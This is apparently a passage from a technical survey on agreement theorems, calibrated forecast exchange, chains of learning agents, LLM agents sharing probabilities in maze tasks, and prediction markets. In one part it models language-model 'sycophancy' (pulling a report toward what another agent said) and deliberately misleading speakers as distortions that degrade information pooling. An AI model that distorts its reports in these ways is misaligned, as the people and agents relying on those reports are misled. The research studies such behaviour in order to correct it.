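Aaronson's proof works by counting disagreements, without comparing the agreed forecast to the one the reasoners would make from their pooled information. Kong and Schoenebeck call it *false consensus* when reasoners agree but leave information unpooled, as in the XOR example.

Matching forecasts may not even last. Suppose there are eight equally common variants and a treatment helps with 1, 2, 5 and 6. Alice can tell 1–4 from 5–8. Bob can recognize variants 1 and 8 but cannot tell the other six apart. If the patient has variant 2, Alice and Bob both say the treatment has a 1/2 chance of helping. But Bob's answer rules out variant 1, so Alice is left with 2, 3 and 4 and moves to 1/3. Their first forecasts matched but were not common knowledge.

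Assuming that the signals are substitutes on average does not rule out false consensus, just as it was too weak to help a pooling formula. In a counterexample from Frongillo and colleagues, Alice and Bob both see the same coin flip, and each also gets a private bit. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. The event they are forecasting happens when the bits differ, so both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails. They agree immediately, and their forecasts are calibrated and fairly informative. Nothing suggests that either has more information to share, even though their two bits together determine whether the event happens.

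The first person's signal reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, and the second person's reduces it from 0.09 to 0, so the signals are substitutes on average. But once both people have seen the coin, neither bit reduces the error without the other.

### When agreement does imply accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues therefore require the signals to be substitutes at every stage of every possible conversation. Messages from Alice narrow her possible signals to some set S, and messages from Bob narrow his to some set T. The pair (S, T) is called a rectangle, because it forms one in a table with Alice's signals as rows and Bob's as columns. *Rectangle substitutes* means that, within every rectangle,

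(error that Alice's signal removes for someone who knows Bob's signal) ≤ (error that Alice's signal removes for someone who knows only the rectangle).

In symbols, let x with subscripts be the best forecast for someone who knows what the subscripts list. Then for every S and T, with averages taken inside the rectangle,

E[(y − x_{S,s₂})²] − E[(y − x*)²] ≤ E[(y − x_{S,T})²] − E[(y − x_{s₁,T})²].

The coin example fails in the rectangle where both have seen heads. There, learning Alice's bit removes an error of 0.09 for someone who knows Bob's bit, but doesn't reduce the error at all for someone who doesn't.

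Now suppose that rectangle substitutes holds and that an exchange of any kind ends with forecasts a and b for which E[(a − b)²]/4 is at most ε. The theorem states that each person's forecast is then close to the pooled-information forecast:

E[(x* − a)²] ≤ 10ε^(1/3), and likewise for b.

The proof asks what Bob would gain by learning Alice's signal in two steps. Write D for the average squared disagreement, E[(a − b)²].

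1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into N narrow intervals, and imagine telling Bob which one contains Alice's forecast. Since his forecast is close to hers, he can almost always guess the interval already. With well-placed cuts, the guess is wrong with probability at most N√D, so the news changes his forecast by at most 2N√D in expected squared terms.
2. Then tell Bob the rest of Alice's signal. By rectangle substitutes, this is worth no more to him than to an outsider who knows only the interval. The outsider already knows Alice's forecast to within 2/N, so it is worth at most 4/N².

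The total is 4/N² + 2N√D. Choosing N = D^(−1/6) makes this 6D^(1/3), which is below 10ε^(1/3) because D is at most 4ε.

The bound is loose as a practical guarantee. A calibrated forecast never has an excess error above 0.25, so the theorem improves on that limit only if ε is below about 0.000016, which means a typical gap of less than 0.8 percentage points between Alice and Bob. But the theorem does show that, under its condition, two people who agree perfectly have the forecast that their pooled information would give, however little they have told each other. They also stay close to agreement if they keep talking, unlike the doctors with the eight variants.

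Rectangle substitutes is a very demanding condition. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when it holds, Alice and Bob need to state only one forecast each, rounded to the nearest percentage point, before each can make a forecast with an excess error of at most 0.0001. One forecast is enough because any two signals that lead Alice to the same forecast must also mean the same thing to Bob. The example with nine variants badly violates this requirement, since Alice says 1/3 whatever her test shows, but the result matters to Bob. Their exchange still pooled all their information, so the condition is sufficient for accurate agreement but not necessary.

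If the inequality fails by at most γ on average, however one divides the signals into rectangles, the bound rises by only γ. In the coin example, γ is 0.09, which is exactly the excess error.

Squared error can also make two forecasts look closer than they are. If Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and Bob puts it at one in a hundred, their squared disagreement is only 0.0001. Frongillo and colleagues extend both the quick-agreement result and the accuracy result to measures under which this disagreement is large, including one based on the logarithms of the probabilities.

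### Independent evidence

Kong and Schoenebeck assume instead that the signals are independent given the outcome. They measure a signal's value by how many bits of uncertainty about the outcome it removes. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. In the example with two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, each signal is worth 0.28 bits and the two together are worth 0.46 bits, less than the sum.

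Suppose that n people have private signals that are independent given the outcome, and that they talk until no one's signal is worth more than ε bits to someone who has heard the conversation. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the information still unshared is then worth at most nε bits in total. The signals remain independent given the outcome after any conversation, because each message depends only on its sender's signal and on what people have already said. The joint value of such signals is at most the sum of their separate values. For example, if each of two people has at most 0.01 bits left to contribute, at most 0.02 bits are missing.

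The same accounting gives a short proof that agreement comes quickly. A yes-or-no event has at most one bit of uncertainty. Each round of forecasts that ends without near-agreement adds at least ε/2 bits to what the group has pooled, so there can be at most 2/ε such rounds.

This guarantee is much tighter than the one from rectangle substitutes, and its assumption is easier to understand. But the assumption rules out shared evidence, so the guarantee would not cover a physician and an AI model that both use the same X-ray.

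### Where exchanges end up

Dawid and Mortera work through exchanges with different outcomes. In one, two experts estimate the price of a car from data on 82 models sold in 1993. The first expert knows 11 features of the car and the second knows nine others. Both treat the features and the price as jointly normal, with averages and correlations that both know. For one car, the experts' initial estimates are about $40,600 and $30,600, and the forecast from their pooled information is $39,739.

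After hearing the first forecast, the second expert jumps to $38,280. By the fifth round the two forecasts are only about $10 apart, but both are still more than $170 too low, so stopping there because they looked the same would have left both experts with inaccurate forecasts. They reach the pooled-information forecast in the tenth round. It takes this long because each forecast reveals only one weighted sum of the speaker's features, so the first expert needs nine forecasts from the second to effectively know all nine features.

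In another of their examples, the exchange stops permanently before all the information is pooled. In a medical version, a drug is at first considered equally likely to raise or lower blood pressure. Alice knows how much the patient's dose changed, and Bob knows how much the patient's blood pressure changed. Each states a full probability distribution for the drug's effect. Alice can't infer anything about the effect from the dose change alone, so her first forecast is the prior. Bob can infer something about the size of the effect from the size of the pressure change, and his forecast reveals that size. Alice combines it with the size of the dose change, which her next forecast reveals to Bob.

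Then the exchange stops. To learn whether the drug raises or lowers blood pressure, Alice and Bob would have to know whether dose and pressure moved in the same direction, and neither forecast reveals a direction. If the dose rose by one unit and the pressure by two, a forecast from their pooled information would be centered on an effect of +1. Alice and Bob instead agree on two equally likely possibilities, centered on +1 and −1. Dawid and Mortera show that the same thing happens when the prior favors one direction. If Bob asked whether the dose had gone up, the answer would settle which of the two possibilities is right.

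They also prove that if an exchange always ends at the prior, whatever the signals are, then no participant's signal is informative on its own. Such a failure is easy to notice, but partial failures like the drug and coin examples are harder to detect because the forecasts have moved and look well informed.

### What each party must know and compute

These results assume that both parties are honest, update exactly by Bayes' rule, and know what the other could have observed. The last assumption matters because each party can interpret the other's forecast only by comparing it with the forecasts that different observations would have produced.

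A single missed inference can make a reasoner certain of something false. If the patient in the nine-variant example instead has variant 5, which the operation helps, the first three messages are the same as before. Bob should then realize that only variants 5 and 6 are left, and say 1/2. If he overlooks this and repeats 1/4, Alice concludes that the variant is one of 1–4. Since her test showed 4–6, she becomes certain that it is variant 4 and that the operation will not help. A deliberate lie by Bob would have the same effect.

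Perfect updating also takes far more computing power than anyone has. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts bear on a question, the prior covers 2^10,000 possible situations. Aaronson shows that parties who can only draw random samples of situations can still imitate ideal Bayesians so closely that someone with a transcript and a full account of what the parties knew could not tell the difference. The parties add noise to their messages to hide small errors in their estimates. The computing time does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both 0.1, that quantity is a billion, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) instead replaces perfect Bayesians with parties who meet weaker calibration conditions.

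### Can rational people have different priors?

Most criticism of Aumann's theorem has focused on its assumption of a common prior. Suppose Alice and Bob share two independent 80% signals that both point to an event, but Alice's prior was 0.5 and Bob's was 0.2. Alice ends at 0.94 and Bob at 0.8. They still disagree after pooling everything they observed, and further exchange will not help.

People may disagree because they read the same sentence differently or weigh the same evidence by different standards. Aaronson argues that these are also differences in priors, because a prior over all possible situations would already include probabilities for each reading of the sentence and each way of weighing the evidence.

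Defenders of the common prior argue that what looks like a difference in priors may be the result of different experience. If Alice's prior seems to differ from Bob's because of her schooling, then the two had the same prior before she went to school. Aaronson credits the economists Cowen and Hanson with pushing this argument back to conception, when genes are the only remaining difference. They then ask how confident anyone should be in an opinion that they would have reversed with different genes.

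This is a good reason for people to be less sure of their priors, but a weaker reason to think that they share one. If we trace a person's beliefs back far enough, we reach a time when they had none, so the regress may end before it reaches a common prior. And if Alice and Bob both gave up their priors as accidents of birth, they would still have to settle on a replacement.

A common prior can also be wrong. Aaronson's guarantees hold on average over the prior the parties share. If they face situations that both consider almost impossible, they may fail to agree, or may agree on a forecast that pooling all their information would not correct.

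### The cost of agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and asks how many messages a group of people and AI systems needs to reach approximate agreement on many tasks. For N agents and M tasks with up to D possible states each, a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

is enough. The first term pays for building a common prior, and the second for reaching agreement once the agents have one.

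The first term depends on the number of possible states, whereas the most surprising feature of Aaronson's bound was that it did not depend on how much there was to know. A task described by 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million states. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128, and doubling the number of tasks multiplies it by 8.

These figures are sufficient, but a better protocol might need far less. Nayebi also proves a lower bound: in some cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Doubling the number of agents multiplies this by 4, and doubling the number of tasks multiplies it by 2. The two bounds are too far apart to show much about how much communication a particular case needs, but both rise with the number of tasks and faster with the number of agents. Because the lower bound is on communication, greater intelligence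 or computing power cannot remove it. Limited computing power makes agreement harder still, and Nayebi's procedure can take exponential time for agents who have to estimate by sampling.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) argues that when a task has very many states, a finite sample will systematically miss rare states where mistakes do great harm. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. People and AI systems could then agree on every case they had examined without discussing the dangerous one. Nayebi therefore recommends focusing oversight on situations where safety is at stake instead of spreading it evenly.

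## Can learning systems pool information by exchanging predictions?

The agreement results so far assume the parties share a correct prior and update it perfectly. A neural network has no such prior, and a doctor could not work out everything a network's forecast of 0.6 implies about an X-ray. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth instead put conditions on the parties' track records, which anyone can compare with past outcomes.

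### Conversation calibration

A new case arrives each day. The model outputs a forecast, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until two successive forecasts are within ε of each other. The outcome is then revealed to both.

*Conversation calibration* requires each party's forecasts to stay calibrated when cases are sorted by what the other party said in the previous round. Suppose that on 50 days the model opened with 0.6 and the doctor replied 0.8. The event must then have happened on 40 of those days. In symbols, if x_k is the forecast in round k, the condition is

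E[y | x_k = v, x_{k−1} = v′] = v for all values v and v′,

where the average covers the days on which the conversation reached round k.

A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, and would stay calibrated even if cases were sorted by the whole conversation. The weaker condition takes much less data to check or enforce. If the parties round their forecasts to the nearest tenth, there are 121 possible pairs of successive forecasts but 14,641 possible four-round conversations, most of which would occur too rarely to compare with outcomes.

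The weaker condition is still enough for quick agreement. On the 50 days above, the doctor's 0.8 matches how often the event happened, so the doctor's average squared error is lower than the model's by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Every disagreement lowers the error in this way, so Aaronson's argument still applies. On all but a fraction δ of days, the parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the same bound as for perfect Bayesians. The cases need not come from a fixed distribution, but the guarantee applies to a long run of days, not to any single conversation.

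An algorithm can turn any existing model into a party that approximately meets the condition, regardless of who the other party is. It uses the model's own prediction in the first round and learns its later replies from the record of past conversations. The algorithm can't be applied to a doctor. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated an AI model's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image, so they would probably have replied with forecasts that were too extreme.

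In another version, the doctor and the other party each name only the treatment they consider best, without stating probabilities. They agree when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of its own. Reaching agreement takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, however many outcomes are possible. With ε and δ both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The results also extend to groups, where it is enough for one member to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others separately.

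None of this ensures that the parties pool their information. In the XOR example, both always predict 1/2, which is conversation-calibrated, and they agree immediately.

### A stronger condition on each party

Collina and colleagues took the next step in *Collaborative Prediction*. They do not aim for the pooled-information forecast itself. Their benchmark is the best function in some chosen class that can use both parties' features, such as the best linear function. The protocol has three steps:

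1. Alice sees her features of the day's case and Bob sees his.
2. Alice states a forecast, Bob replies, and they take turns for exactly K rounds, even if they agree earlier. The last forecast is the final one.
3. Both learn the outcome and update their learning algorithms.

The requirement on each party is to have no *conversation swap regret*. Take the days on which Alice said v′ and Bob then said v. Looking back, Bob should not have been able to lower his error on those days by swapping his forecast for any one function of his own features. If S is the set of those days and H_B is the class of functions available to Bob, then

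sum over t in S of (v − yₜ)² ≤ sum over t in S of (h(x_{B,t}) − yₜ)² for every h in H_B.

In practice the inequality holds only approximately, with an error that becomes negligible over many days. The condition implies conversation calibration because H_B includes constants, and the best constant for those days is the share on which the event happened. It also requires Bob to have used all the information that a function in H_B could extract from his features, given what Alice just said.

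The earlier example with two coin flips shows the effect. The flips a and b are each 1 or −1. Alice sees a, Bob sees a + b, and both want to predict b. Alice first predicts 0, and Bob replies with half of what he sees. When he says 0, b must be −a. If Alice still answered 0 on those days, switching to −a would remove all her error, so the condition forces her to learn from the record to say −a.

Any standard learning algorithm that is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best function in hindsight can be adapted to meet the condition. Alice runs a separate copy for each combination of her round and the range containing Bob's previous forecast. Each copy learns only from the days when its combination occurs. If the conversation has ten rounds and forecasts are divided into ten ranges, she needs 41 copies, one for her opening round and ten for each of her four later rounds.

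### The weak-learning condition

Alice can check her forecasts only against functions of her own features, and Bob only against functions of his. Connecting these checks to functions of both sets of features requires another assumption, the *weak-learning condition*. Under this condition, for any distribution of cases, if some joint function beats the best constant forecast by γ, then a function of Alice's features alone or of Bob's alone beats that constant forecast by at least w(γ), where w(γ) is positive whenever γ is. This single-person function may be only slightly better than the constant forecast, even if the joint function is perfect.

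If a sequence of forecasts has no swap regret against either party's functions, the weak-learning condition implies that it has none against joint functions either. On the days when the forecast was v, no constant does better than v. If a joint function did better on those days, the condition would imply that one party's own functions could too, which contradicts the lack of swap regret. The same reasoning applies to every value of v. Collina and colleagues call this a boosting theorem, after the machine-learning technique of building an accurate predictor from many weak ones.

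Alice's forecasts pass her checks and Bob's pass his, but the argument needs one sequence that passes both. By the agreement result, if K is large enough, there is a round in which the two parties' forecasts are close on nearly all days, and that round's forecasts approximately pass both sets of checks. Later rounds cannot be much less accurate, so the final forecasts also compete with the best joint function. The parties talk for all K rounds because if they stopped on agreeing, the final forecasts would come from different rounds on different days, and the argument would not apply to that mixture.

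Linear functions with bounded coefficients satisfy the weak-learning condition. A joint linear function is the sum of a part that uses Alice's features and a part that uses Bob's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one part must be too, and a scaled-down version of that part beats the constant. For functions whose values lie between −C and C (with C at least 1/2), w(γ) is γ²/(16C²). If C is 1 and the joint function improves on the constant by 0.1, one party alone can improve on it by at least 0.0006.

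The bound on the coefficients matters. Suppose Alice sees pure noise and Bob sees the same noise plus 1% of the signal. Subtracting Alice's feature from Bob's and multiplying by 100 recovers the signal exactly, but Bob's feature is almost useless alone. With a fainter signal and larger coefficients, the improvement he gets from it could be arbitrarily small.

For bounded linear functions, the average squared error of the final forecasts approaches that of the best linear function of all the features, even though neither party shares a feature. The proven rates are very slow. For perfect Bayesians, the bound on the excess error falls as K^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. For learning algorithms over T days, it falls roughly as T^(−1/56), so halving it takes about 70 quadrillion times as many days. Actual performance can be much better, as in the example with two coin flips,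 where Alice's second forecast was already right. Collina and colleagues did not test the protocol on data, and they assume both parties are honest.

The protocol can also do better than the benchmark. In the earlier example where the event happens only if exactly one of two signals is high, the best linear function has a squared error of 0.179. The protocol would have a lower error because Alice's first forecast reveals her signal, and Bob's condition applies separately to the days on which she said 0.8. On those days the event happens exactly when his own signal is low, so his condition requires him to predict it perfectly.

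### Can the conditions be relaxed?

Collina and colleagues prove that forecasts with no ordinary regret can still fail to pool Alice's and Bob's information, even for linear functions. Having no ordinary regret means that, over all days together, the forecasts do at least as well as any function of Alice's features alone and any function of Bob's alone. Bob's first forecasts in the coin example already meet this condition. Their squared error is 1/2, compared with 1 for the best linear function of Alice's feature and 1/2 for the best one of Bob's. Using both features together would allow an error of 0.

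The weak-learning condition is also necessary, at least for this kind of proof. Whenever it fails, there are cases in which a joint function beats the best constant prediction but neither party's own functions do. If both parties always predict that constant, neither has swap regret, yet their predictions are worse than the joint function's. This happens in the XOR example if the class of joint functions includes XOR. If the class contains only linear functions, the condition holds, but the guarantee is trivial because the best linear function is itself the constant 1/2.

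Substitutes are a special case of the weak-learning condition. Collina and colleagues call two classes of functions substitutes if adding one party's features to the other's never removes more error than the added features would remove alone. A joint improvement of γ is the error Alice's features remove alone plus the error Bob's then remove, which is at most what Bob's would remove alone. The two separate improvements therefore total at least γ, so one of them is at least γ/2 and the weak-learning condition holds. It can also hold without substitutes, as in the coin example, where Alice's feature removes no error alone but removes an error of 1/2 once Bob's is available.

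This more general result has a weaker conclusion. Under weak learning, parties who agree match only the best function in the chosen class, whereas under rectangle substitutes they are close to the pooled-information forecast. For linear functions, though, the result needs no assumption about how the signals are related. Whatever their common prior, two Bayesians who talk for long enough do at least about as well as the best bounded linear function of everything they saw.

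*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies any short exchange of bits that leads to a good decision, not only exchanges of forecasts. It proves that weak learning is enough for such an exchange to exist, with a length that does not depend on how much the parties can observe. Such an exchange can also exist without weak learning, as in the XOR example, where one bit from each party settles the question.

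Agreement can be a poor substitute for such an exchange. Bedaywi and colleagues construct tasks that the parties could solve with c well-chosen bits, but in which they immediately agree on an action with an expected reward of only 2^(−c/2), on a scale up to 1. With c = 10, that is about 0.03. If the parties continue until their agreement is permanent, they are guaranteed a reward of at least 2^(−c/2), but this may take a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of different observations a party might make. Sending the observation outright would take only about log₂ n bits.

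Their alternative sorts each party's possible observations into groups that matter for the decision, and each party reports only the group its observation falls into. The number of bits can be exponential in c, and they prove that no efficient method for finding perfect protocols can avoid this in general unless P = NP. The method also needs the joint distribution of observations, and its running time grows with n, so it can't be used on raw X-rays, where n is astronomically large. The protocol in *Collaborative Prediction* needs only an algorithm that can learn from X-rays.

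### Chains of agents

In many AI systems, information flows in one direction. For example, a long document may be split among several language models, each sending a short message to the next. Kearns and colleagues study regression networks, which are a simple model of such a system. Each agent uses some of the features and its predecessors' predictions, and the benchmark is the best linear forecast from all the features.

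The *depth* D of a path through such a network is the number of agents on it. Its *coverage* M is a number such that any M consecutive agents on the path together see all the features. If each agent sees one of ten features, in a fixed rotation, M is 10. A smaller M means that the features recur more often along the path.

The error cannot rise along the path, because each agent could repeat the prediction it received. Any drop in squared error equals the average squared change in the prediction. The total drop is limited, so a long path must contain a block of M agents over which the prediction hardly changes. Together those agents saw every feature, and none could improve the prediction much, so it must already be close to the best linear one. This resembles the argument about agreement, with a run of nearly identical predictions in place of two parties who agree. Kearns and colleagues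 used it to derive a bound on the excess error proportional to M/√D.

Progress can be slow in practice as well as in the bound. Let z₁ to z₅ be independent standard normal variables, and let the agents' features be z₁, z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₂, z₄ − z₃ and z₅ − z₄, in rotation. The target is z₅, which is the sum of all five. Always predicting 0 has a squared error of 1. Fitting the regressions in order gives:

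| Agents so far | Complete passes through the features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.21 |

In the first pass, only the last agent learns anything, because no earlier feature is correlated with the target. Each further pass lets earlier features cancel a little more of the noise. Pal (2026), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation*, proves that the error in this family of examples is at least 1/(36√p) after p passes, when p is less than the number of features.

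Pal's result matches the original bound's dependence on depth, but the family covers only depths below M². *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, September 2026) covers the full range. In the worst case, the excess error can stay above a fixed constant up to depth M², and beyond that it falls in proportion to M²/D. With ten features in rotation, a chain may therefore need about 100 agents before the bound on its excess error starts to fall. After that, doubling the chain's length halves the bound.

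The proof of the better upper bound works up from shorter paths to longer ones. The bound for a path half as long shows that the error is already small by the middle, so little error remains for the second half to remove. This makes it easier to find a block over which the prediction barely changes, and the original argument then gives the bound for the whole path.

For the lower bound, Bateni and colleagues built nearly identical features. The features share one large component and differ only in small ones, which shift slightly from each agent to the next. Part of the target lies in these small components. Each agent's feature is so similar to the previous agent's that the agent can remove only a tiny share of the remaining error.

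The "constant" error in this proof is small, about 0.00008 for features whose average square is at most 2. The result establishes how the worst case scales, but not that chains of ordinary length fail badly. The worst-case distribution also changes with the depth. For any fixed distribution and M, the excess error shrinks by at least a constant factor with every M agents, which is eventually much faster than M²/D. The chains that Kearns and colleagues tested on two real datasets converged quickly.

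The same rates apply to yes-or-no outcomes if the agents fit logistic regressions and pass on log-odds. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced this version, originally with the weaker M/√D bound.

Bateni and colleagues' companion paper on optimal networks shows that a designer who can choose the network can guarantee exact pooling by letting each agent hear from two predecessors. If each agent hears from only one, no finite chain guarantees exact pooling of three or more features. In that case, a designer who knows the distribution can give each new agent the feature most closely correlated with the remaining error. On a suitable scale, the excess error is then at most 1/(D + 1), which matches the best possible worst-case rate up to a constant factor.

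An example with three features partly shows why a second predecessor helps. An agent with one feature and one incoming prediction can combine only those two numbers, but the best forecast may need three. With a second incoming prediction, the agent has three numbers, and if none of them is redundant, it can reproduce any linear function of the three features. Features that look useless at first are harder to handle, because a prediction of 0 gives the next agent no information. The network that solves this problem for d features uses on the order of d² agents, and no design can always succeed with fewer than that order. If the designer knows the distribution, the depth needed falls from order d log d to order d.

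### Probabilities and bare recommendations

Groups of language models often do badly when each model holds only part of the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites results from HiddenBench, which tests how well groups combine such evidence. Groups drawn from 15 models were 30.1% accurate, while a single model with all the information reached 80.7%. One possible reason for the gap is that the models send each other the wrong kind of message.

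Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare two kinds of short message, a recommended action and a probability for each action. They start with a task called *chained parity*. There are K random bits, each 1 or −1. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. Let S_j be the product of the first j bits. The probability that "yes" is the right action is

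1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K,

with positive weights that keep the result between 0 and 1. Each product after the first depends on both parties' bits.

Suppose three bits have weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 and values 1, −1 and 1. The table shows each speaker's own estimate under the two kinds of message.

| Round | Speaker | Estimate when exchanging probabilities | Estimate when exchanging actions |
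|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 0.70 (says yes) |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 0.55 (says yes) |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 0.70 (says yes) |

Alice can infer from Bob's 0.55 that the second bit is −1, and with her third bit she calculates 0.45, so the right answer is no. She would learn nothing from a "yes" alone, because Bob would have said yes whatever his bit was. With these weights, exchanging actions leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases, however long the parties continue. They agree from the start, so quick agreement on an action doesn't show that they have pooled their evidence. Exchanging probabilities recovers the pooled-information forecast after K rounds if different sets of bits always lead to different probabilities.

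Exchanging probabilities works in this task, even though the products are XORs, because each weight is positive. Every new bit therefore shifts the forecast, and the listener can infer the bit from the shift. If α₁ were 0, Alice's opening forecast would be 1/2 whatever her first bit was, so Bob could not use his own.

Reading evidence from small differences between probabilities requires accurate reports. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker whose true estimate is p but who reports

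1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2),

where q is the previous speaker's forecast. A value of c above 1 represents overconfidence, and a positive λ represents sycophancy, a pull toward what the other party just said. If Bob's estimate is 0.55 after Alice's 0.70, with c = 1 and λ = 0.5, he reports 0.65. Anyone who knows the distortion can subtract the 0.10 that came from Alice and recover 0.55.

Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past cases can do this without knowing c or λ in advance. The correction takes the distorted report and the previous forecast as inputs and learns to predict the right action, much like stacking applied to each round of a conversation. With enough data, it recovers the speaker's true estimate from this or any other fixed distortion that is invertible, meaning that different estimates always produce different reports for a given previous forecast. If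 c is 0, the speaker only echoes the other party, and no correction can recover the lost evidence. The proof also does not cover a speaker who tries to mislead by changing the distortion from case to case.

### The maze experiments

Shi and colleagues then used a maze on a 6 × 6 grid, with about 30% of the cells as walls. Two agents each see a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. At each step they exchange up to four rounds of messages about the next move. They solve the maze only if every move is correct.

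Small neural networks trained on the task behaved as the theory predicts. Their success rose over the four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Adding overconfidence and sycophancy to the messages made performance collapse. A correction based on both the current and previous messages recovered nearly all of the loss.

They also tested four older or smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 30 mazes with ten runs each. Exchanging stated probabilities worked slightly better than exchanging actions for GPT-4.1-mini, and about the same or worse for the other three. They then fitted corrections to the probabilities on 100 other mazes and passed the corrected probabilities between the models. After four rounds, every model's mean success was at least twice as high as with raw probabilities, and the messages were better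 calibrated.

Doubling the success rate may take only a small improvement in accuracy per move. The shortest route from corner to corner has ten moves, so if mistakes were independent, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% per move would raise the success rate from 11% to 22%.

Some of the gain also has little to do with pooling evidence. The route runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A control rule left the models' probabilities alone unless they favored up or left, and then replaced them with 50% down and 50% right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the learned correction. For GPT-5, the learned correction was slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that it preserved some useful information about the particular maze. The main comparison is also uneven, because the action messages were not corrected using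 labelled mazes.

Another way to get a probability is to ask a model the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, this worked about as well as correcting its stated probabilities, though it needs ten times as many responses. For GPT-5.4-nano, it worked no better than using the uncorrected stated probabilities, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer, which gave that answer too high a probability.

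The researchers also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send full written responses, including reasoning or anything else they chose to tell the other agent. Success was close to zero in every round. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, but it could not reliably reconstruct the missing information from another model's account. A few corrected probabilities helped it more than the full response did.

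## How well do prediction markets pool what traders know?

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen. The basic contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 80% expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average, so buying it at 60 cents or selling it at 90 looks profitable to them. People therefore often read the price as a probability. Traders also earn money by improving the forecast, so the market doesn't depend on their goodwill.

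### How a market scoring rule works

In a small market, a buyer may wait a long time for a seller. The economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* avoids this with an automated market maker, funded by a sponsor, that always quotes a price. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, call it one of the most popular mechanisms for online prediction markets.

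Let q₁ be the number of contracts the market maker has sold that pay $1 if the event happens, and q₀ the number that pay $1 if it doesn't. The rule uses a cost function,

C(q₁, q₀) = b log(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)),

where log is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. Each trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The current price of a contract on the event is the rate at which C rises with q₁,

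p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)).

Before anyone trades, both quantities are zero and the price is 0.5. With b = $100, a trader who wants to move the price to 0.8 must buy about 139 contracts. They cost $92, or 66 cents each on average, because the price rises as the trader buys. If the event happens, the contracts pay $139 and the trader gains $47. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $92.

Moving the price from p to p′ earns b log(p′/p) if the event happens and b log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A move from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.47b if the event happens and loses 0.92b if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 0.47b − 0.2 × 0.92b, or about 0.19b. As with any proper scoring rule, a trader who trades only once maximizes their expected gain by moving the price to their true belief.

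Now suppose that the first trader had one of the two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, and that a second trader has the other. The second trader can infer from the price of 0.8 that the first signal was favorable. If the second signal is favorable too, the right forecast from both signals is 0.94, and the second trader buys until the price reaches it. The purchase earns 0.16b if the event happens and loses 1.22b if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 0.08b.

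The sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last prices, because each trader is rewarded for the change from the previous trader's price. If the event happens, the two traders together gain 0.63b. With a starting price of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most b log 2, or about 0.69b, which happens if the final price is exactly right. A sponsor who sets b at $100 therefore loses at most about $69, no matter how many people trade.

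Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a trader's expected reward is proportional to how many bits of uncertainty the trade removes, given what earlier trades have revealed. Each bit is worth 0.69b, so the first 80% signal, which removes 0.28 bits, has an expected gain of 0.19b.

### Do traders learn from the price?

The second trader reached 0.94 only by treating the price as evidence. A trader who ignores that evidence stops buying once the price reaches their own estimate. If every trader puts the probability at 0.8 and learns nothing from the price, the price will never rise above 0.8, even if their evidence is entirely separate.

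Yu and colleagues study traders who are averse to risk and don't change their beliefs as they trade. Under one common model of risk aversion, the price settles at the geometric mean of the traders' beliefs. Yu and colleagues also cite results in which it settles at the median belief or at the average belief weighted by wealth. Such a market acts as another pooling formula, and its forecasts can be as underconfident as those of the others.

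Markets can do much better if traders share a common prior and draw the right inferences. The main result is a 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky, which *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) restates and extends. The theorem depends on whether the contract is *separable*. A contract is not separable if, for some prior, its payoff is uncertain but every trader's private information leads to the same expected value.

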